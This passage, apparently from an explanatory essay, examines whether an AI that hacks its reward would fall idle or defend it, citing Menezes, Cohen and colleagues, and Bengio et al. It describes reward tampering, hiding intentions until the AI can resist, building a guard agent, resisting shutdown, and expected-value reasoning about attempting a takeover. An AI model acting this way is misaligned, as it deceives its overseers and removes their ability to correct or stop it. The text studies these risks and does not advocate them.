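Step 4 fails for a program that evaluates its future with its current utility function, like the realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' chess example. If the rewrite counts as one move, the original function gives the unsolved grid a utility of −1, so this program will solve the puzzle for a utility of 98 instead. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds that even such an agent has no absolute guarantee of keeping its reward function. The objection doesn't apply to the example system, whose goal is the number itself.

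The last step is the doubtful one for the example system. In Menezes's puzzle, the new function gives infinite utility to every outcome, including being unplugged, so the program has no reason to resist. Eurisko did something similar when it changed its standards so that doing nothing would satisfy them. But a system that has only seized its reward signal still has the goal of getting reward, and it will get none after someone switches it off.

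A wireheaded superintelligence may not have reached its maximum reward. Yampolskiy describes a machine that turns all the matter it can reach into memory to store an ever larger number as its reward. Each extra bit of memory roughly doubles the largest number it can hold, so without a fixed limit on the reward, the machine would always have a reason to expand.

*The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* reports a joking tweet in which the AI researcher Joscha Bach made a claim like Menezes's. Bach's "theorem" is that a superintelligence won't take on any task harder than hacking its own reward. It is named after the easygoing hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971) has a similar law of least resistance, under which a clever machine first works out whether doing a task or getting out of it would be easier.

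*The Lebowski Theorem*, a post on LessWrong, describes a system whose reward depends on how many smiles its cameras count. The system could convert the solar system into tiny smiling faces, but it would be quicker and safer to feed the cameras pictures of smiles or bribe someone to change its code. The usual objection is that a clever system would know that fake smiles don't count. Defenders of the theorem reply that if designers could make a machine understand what counts as a smile, they could presumably make it understand what counts as a catastrophe too.

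That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the first task is easy and the second is hard. But the theorem has another weakness, because a system may keep acting after it hacks its reward. One commenter on the post predicted that people would switch off such a system within a few days. Another asked whether the theorem assumes a lazy AI. A program doesn't get tired, so it has no reason to prefer an easy plan unless effort reduces its reward. If defending the hacked reward for centuries brings more reward than sitting still, a reward maximiser will defend it.

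### Why it might defend its reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) start with the same kind of tampering and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* gives a simple version of their argument. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A system sees the number through a camera and receives it as a reward. Its past rewards always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so it can't yet tell which of the two determines its reward.

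To find out whether its reward depends on what the camera records, the system puts a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so from then on the system tries to make the camera record a 1 for as long as possible. Asteroids, cosmic rays and people could all interfere with the camera, and more energy can always make it a little safer. The system would therefore compete with us for all the usable energy on Earth.

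The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen defends in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The table lists them in plain words, each with a kind of system for which it might not hold.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced system | A system that might escape it |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do. | One that earns high rewards without ever asking where they come from |
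| It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them. | One that mostly imitates people |
| It doesn't dismiss in advance the idea that its reward depends only on the signal. | One that has never seen anything but chessboards |
| It can test this idea cheaply. | One that plans only a short way ahead |
| It can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, if it has enough possible actions. | One sealed in a room with its operator |
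| It can probably beat a weaker opponent in any contest it is possible to win. | One that is not far enough ahead of us |

Critics of the first assumption say that a trained system may never pursue reward for its own sake. A chess program, for example, can get a lot of reward just by trying to win at chess. Cohen replies with the example of a system that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out what earns points in each game, and it could apply the same habit to its own reward. This shows that a very general system must be able to pursue reward deliberately. It is weaker evidence that the system would do so everywhere, since people chase points in video games without wanting to wirehead.

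The first four assumptions explain why a system would tamper with its reward. We can grant them for the example system, because it has already done so. The last two concern whether it could then resist us, which depends on what it still knows. A system that had lost its knowledge of mathematics and much of engineering might no longer be able to.

Wireheading by itself would not make a superintelligence weaker. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* compares such a system to a heroin addict, as Pearce did, but points out that there is no reason to expect a high reward to impair its thinking as heroin would. It could still choose its actions as well as before, and would use all of them to defend the reward.

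### How much knowledge the defence is worth

A simple model shows which knowledge a system would keep for this purpose. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 at each step, and after each step there is a 2% chance that it loses the reward for good. Its expected total is 1/0.02 = 50. Some knowledge, such as how to maintain its power supply, would cut the risk to 1%, but storing and using it would reduce the reward by 0.01 at each step. The expected total with this knowledge is 0.99/0.01 = 99, so the system keeps it.

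Suppose the system also knows the history of opera. Keeping this knowledge lowers the reward by another 0.01 per step and reduces the remaining risk only slightly, from 1% to 0.995%, perhaps by helping the system win over the people nearby. The expected total would fall to 0.98/0.00995, or about 98.5, so the system would discard the knowledge. In general, knowledge is worth keeping if it cuts the risk by a larger fraction than it cuts the reward. If knowing about opera lowered the reward by only 0.001 per step, the total would be about 99.4 and the system would keep the knowledge. Since storing knowledge takes few resources, a real system might discard very little.

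The result also depends on how far ahead the system looks. Keeping knowledge of the power supply reduces the reward immediately and increases it only later. A system that counted only the next one or two steps would discard the knowledge. With three steps, keeping and discarding it are almost equally good, and with four or more the system keeps it. This is why Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sightedness as a possible safeguard, and why a machine that aims only at its next step needs to know so little.

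A patient system would never consider itself safe enough. The table shows how the expected total grows as the risk falls, without counting the resources that knowledge requires.

| Risk of loss per step | All steps count equally | Each step counts 1% less than the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 34 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 99 |

If all steps count equally, halving the risk doubles the total, however small the risk already is. If later steps count less, the total can't exceed 100, so beyond some point further protection adds almost nothing to it.

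Bostrom makes the related point that a machine with a seemingly limited goal could keep using more resources. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of his book, describes a machine whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it can still use more resources to become more certain that there are ten. Similarly, a wireheaded system whose only goal is to keep one number high could use any amount of resources to make sure the number stays high.

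Some members of the reading group objected that people settle for what is good enough, and that a sensible machine would do the same. Others answered that nothing forces a designer to build it that way. Both may be right, because a system that stopped once its expected total reward passed 1,000 would need only modest defences, while a maximiser would keep building them. Gallow gives some support to the worry in *Instrumental Divergence*, where he uses decision theory to find that even agents with randomly chosen desires tend to favour choices that leave less to chance.

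### Which fields it would need

People are the first threat to a wireheaded system's reward. The system needs to predict what they will do, mislead or persuade them, and keep them out of its computers. If they attack, it needs strategy and some knowledge of weapons. It also has to replace worn-out parts and get electricity, which takes engineering, chemistry and probably an understanding of how factories and markets work.

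Other threats come from nature. Cosmic rays can flip a stored bit from 1 to 0. The simplest defence is to store three copies of each bit and use the majority value. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping between checks, the majority will be wrong only about three times in a million. A machine can run this scheme without understanding it. But it needs mathematics to design a better scheme, or to notice that the three copies sit so close together that one particle could flip them all.

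Over longer periods, the system would have to watch for comets, and in a few billion years it would have to leave the dying Sun. These tasks could require almost any part of physics. The system also can't know in advance which field it will need to deal with an unfamiliar danger, so a very patient system has a reason to keep knowledge that looks useless now, or at least the ability to relearn it.

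A superintelligence that maintained these defences would keep its knowledge of mathematics longer than almost any other knowledge, because nearly all of the defences depend on it. It could lose its knowledge of wine tasting and the history of opera much earlier, and of medicine too if nobody was left to treat. It might eventually fail Bostrom's test of exceeding humans in "virtually all domains", but it would still have the knowledge that makes it hard to stop.

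### Leaving the work to another machine

The system might not need to keep its knowledge if it built a second machine to guard its reward. Cohen's essay considers such a "helper agent" in reply to the idea that we could simply turn off a misbehaving AI. Turning off the original machine wouldn't solve the problem, because the helper would still be extremely capable, and its only aim would be to secure the reward of a computer that might no longer be running. The commenter who expected people to switch off a wireheaded system within days made an exception for one with another AI looking after it, which could enjoy its maximum reward "until the sun burns out".

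The original machine could then forget mathematics, physics and everything else, but the guard would have to be very reliable. In the model above, the system's expected total is 99 if it keeps its own knowledge. A perfectly reliable guard that also held the risk at 1%, at no loss to the system, would raise the total to 100. But if the guard has a one in a thousand chance per step of failing or turning against the system, the risk rises to 1.1% and the expected total drops to 1/0.011, or about 91. Handing over the work is better only if that chance is below about one in 10,000.

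The guard must also not wirehead, so its goal would have to be to keep the first machine's reward high, not its own. The first machine would have to know how to build a system that keeps such a goal, which is close to the problem that AI safety researchers are trying to solve for humans. The first machine could check the design only while it still had its knowledge. Afterwards it would depend entirely on the guard.

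Whether the first machine is still a superintelligence then depends on whether the guard counts as part of it. The same question arises when a system uses a calculator for its arithmetic. The danger to people is the same either way. Even a guard that understands nothing could be dangerous, just as a minefield can still kill people after the army that laid it has left.

### Before and after a takeover

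*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) compares a system that learns from rewards to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. The trainer can control the bear only until it is grown and realises it can take the fish. Similarly, a system that understands how its training works may see that every past success ended with a high number in part of a computer's memory. If it can write to that memory, it can give itself the highest reward at every step, whether or not it does what people ask.

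The system can also foresee that people would notice the tampering and stop it, so it has to secure electricity, spare parts and freedom from interference first. Until it has a workable plan for this, its best strategy is to behave well and hide its intentions. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the mere prospect of tampering later gives a system a reason to preserve itself, deceive people and gather power now.

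If this is right, most of the danger comes before the system wireheads, while its understanding is still intact. Even if Menezes is entirely right about what happens afterwards, people would be no safer, because the system would disable everyone who could disturb it before it fell idle and forgot mathematics.

Bengio and colleagues assume, however, that training produces a system that aims at reward. A commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* thought it more likely that a system would pursue something correlated with reward, and might fill the universe with chessboards. Such a system could be just as dangerous without being a wireheader.

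People might also offer the system a deal, promising to leave its reward at the maximum for ever, which would require little of them. Suppose the system thinks this promise leaves a 1% risk of loss per step, so the deal is worth 100 steps of maximum reward. A successful takeover would cut the risk to 0.1% and be worth 1,000 steps, but a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. It should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 10%. Bengio and colleagues expect, more generally, that such a deal would last only until the AI is strong enough to break it. They add that a system which expects people to replace it soon may act sooner. If it had only five steps left, the deal would be worth 5 steps, and a chance of success above 0.5% would justify an attempt.

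Offering the system resources elsewhere may not remove the conflict either. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) considers whether letting advanced AI expand into space would reduce its reasons to fight us on Earth. It notes that control of the reward is a separate reason for conflict, because people could still interfere with the reward even if everyone had plenty of energy and matter.

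A less careful system might seize its reward at the first opportunity, as Aslanides's agent did. People could then find it idle and switch it off. Such early failures would be fairly harmless, but they would lead developers to protect the reward better. Menezes concludes that better protection paradoxically makes a designed superintelligence more dangerous. The longer a system takes to reach its own utility function, the more likely it is to start an evolutionary process first, and Menezes thinks evolved superintelligences would put their own survival above everything else. Breaking better protection also requires a more capable system, which will know more when it succeeds.

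### Competition with systems that keep learning

Even if a wireheaded system could safely forget most of what it knew, others might overtake it. Suppose there are 100 equally powerful machines, of which 90 wirehead and stop developing. The other ten go on learning, and their combined power grows by 5% a year. After about 45 years, the ten overtake the other 90 combined. Over time, most of the power would belong to systems that value better models of the world, or at least behave as if they did.

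In the Future of Life Institute's *Joscha Bach and Anthony Aguirre on Digital Physics*, Bach says that an AI need not want to go on existing, but that the systems which last tend to be those that act as if they do. He adds that a system without a good overall model of its situation will lose to others that understand how it is deluded. A commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* applied the same reasoning to civilisations, arguing that even if many members of a civilisation wirehead, those who don't will determine its future, so wireheading is a poor explanation of why we have never met any aliens.

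This argument is about which systems will be common, not which are possible. A machine that has stopped learning may lose to its rivals in 45 years but still be a superintelligence until then. Selection also doesn't always favour understanding. Bacteria have survived for billions of years without any, and a wireheaded machine with strong defences might outlast a curious one that took more risks.

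The selection argument also assumes that the system has competitors. A system that had taken over the world to protect its reward would have removed them, and Bach himself sees no obvious reason why a mind the size of a planet would want any. A defender of the argument can reply that even a sole ruler has to cope with accidents, decay and disagreements among its own copies, and that if it stops adapting it will eventually break up into parts that compete again, as large empires often have. But an empire consists of people with their own aims, whereas a machine could make its copies identical and check them against each other. That would delay the breakup, perhaps for a very long time, and the machine would also need to keep some of its mathematics to do the checking.
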